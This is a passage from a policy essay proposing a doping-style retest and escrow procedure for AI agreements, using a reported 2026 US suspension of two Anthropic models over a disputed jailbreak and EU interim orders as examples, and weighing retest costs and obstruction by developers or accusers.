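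Governments can already act faster and more broadly than this. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable's launch. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order was based on a disputed jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic called it disproportionate.

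Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been relaxed, and it restored global access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the models returned after weeks of negotiation, with new guardrails and classifiers to deal with jailbreaks.

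The suspension lasted 18 days, slightly longer than the whole hypothetical procedure, so a retest need not have delayed the models' return. Testing the models that came back could not show whether the original accusation was correct, though the new safeguards may well have been the right practical response. An agreement that allows emergency measures should require the escrow holder to lock the accused version before anyone starts to repair it.

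A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). EU competition law has a more developed test for temporary orders. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises a decision that made Meta restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The Commission acted to prevent "serious and irreparable harm" while it investigated, and the order can last up to three years.

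That test would suit an AI agreement, but the time limit would not. A restriction based on one unconfirmed test should end if the retest does not confirm the first result, or after about three weeks if the retest has not happened. If the retest is inconclusive and the agreement provides for a further round, the tribunal could extend a narrow restriction until that round is over.

### Cost

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a test made up of short requests. In sport, laboratories charged an average of $267 for an A analysis and $465 for a B, according to a 2006 WADA study cited by the Sports Integrity Initiative. A test of 300 exchanges of 2,000 tokens would cost about $35 at the price Schnabl and colleagues paid to run a small model on secure hardware. Even if a large model cost a hundred times as much, the computing would cost about $3,500.

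Paying people to score the transcripts would cost more. If three scorers each spent ten minutes on every one of 300 transcripts, they would need 150 hours in total, and the further round of 3,000 trials would take 1,500. An AI system could pick out the plain refusals and people could check a random sample of those, leaving far fewer transcripts to read in full. Tests of whether an agent can break into a realistic network would be much more expensive, because somebody has to build a new network each time.

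Charging the accused for the retest, as WADA allows, would be harsh on a small developer with a good defence. A fairer rule would have the accuser pay unless the retest confirms the breach. The member countries would still have to share the fixed costs of the escrow holder and the retester, since both might go years without a case.

### Obstruction by the accused

A developer that expects to lose will try to avoid the retest. Scher and Thiergart think outside evaluations will almost certainly need developers to take part, but not necessarily to be honest. The invented procedure gets most of that participation from the developer before any accusation, when it has less reason to refuse. By day 0 the developer has already deposited the system and logged the hashes, and other people hold the keys.

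Athletes also have most of the remaining opportunities, and the sporting rules on absence, refusals to sign and interference would apply with little change.

A developer can also ask a court in its own country for an order against the retest. If the copies and the retester are abroad, the order may not stop the retest, but it could keep the developer's own staff from attending. The retest should then go ahead with the witness present, and the developer should not be able to complain later that its staff were absent, because it sought the order that kept them away.

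Accusers can also obstruct a retest. A government that has already had a rival's product restricted may be slow to hand over its records. In sport, a missed deadline usually doesn't help a suspended athlete. An AI agreement should let the restriction lapse if the accuser is late with the records, and keep it in force if the developer causes the delay.
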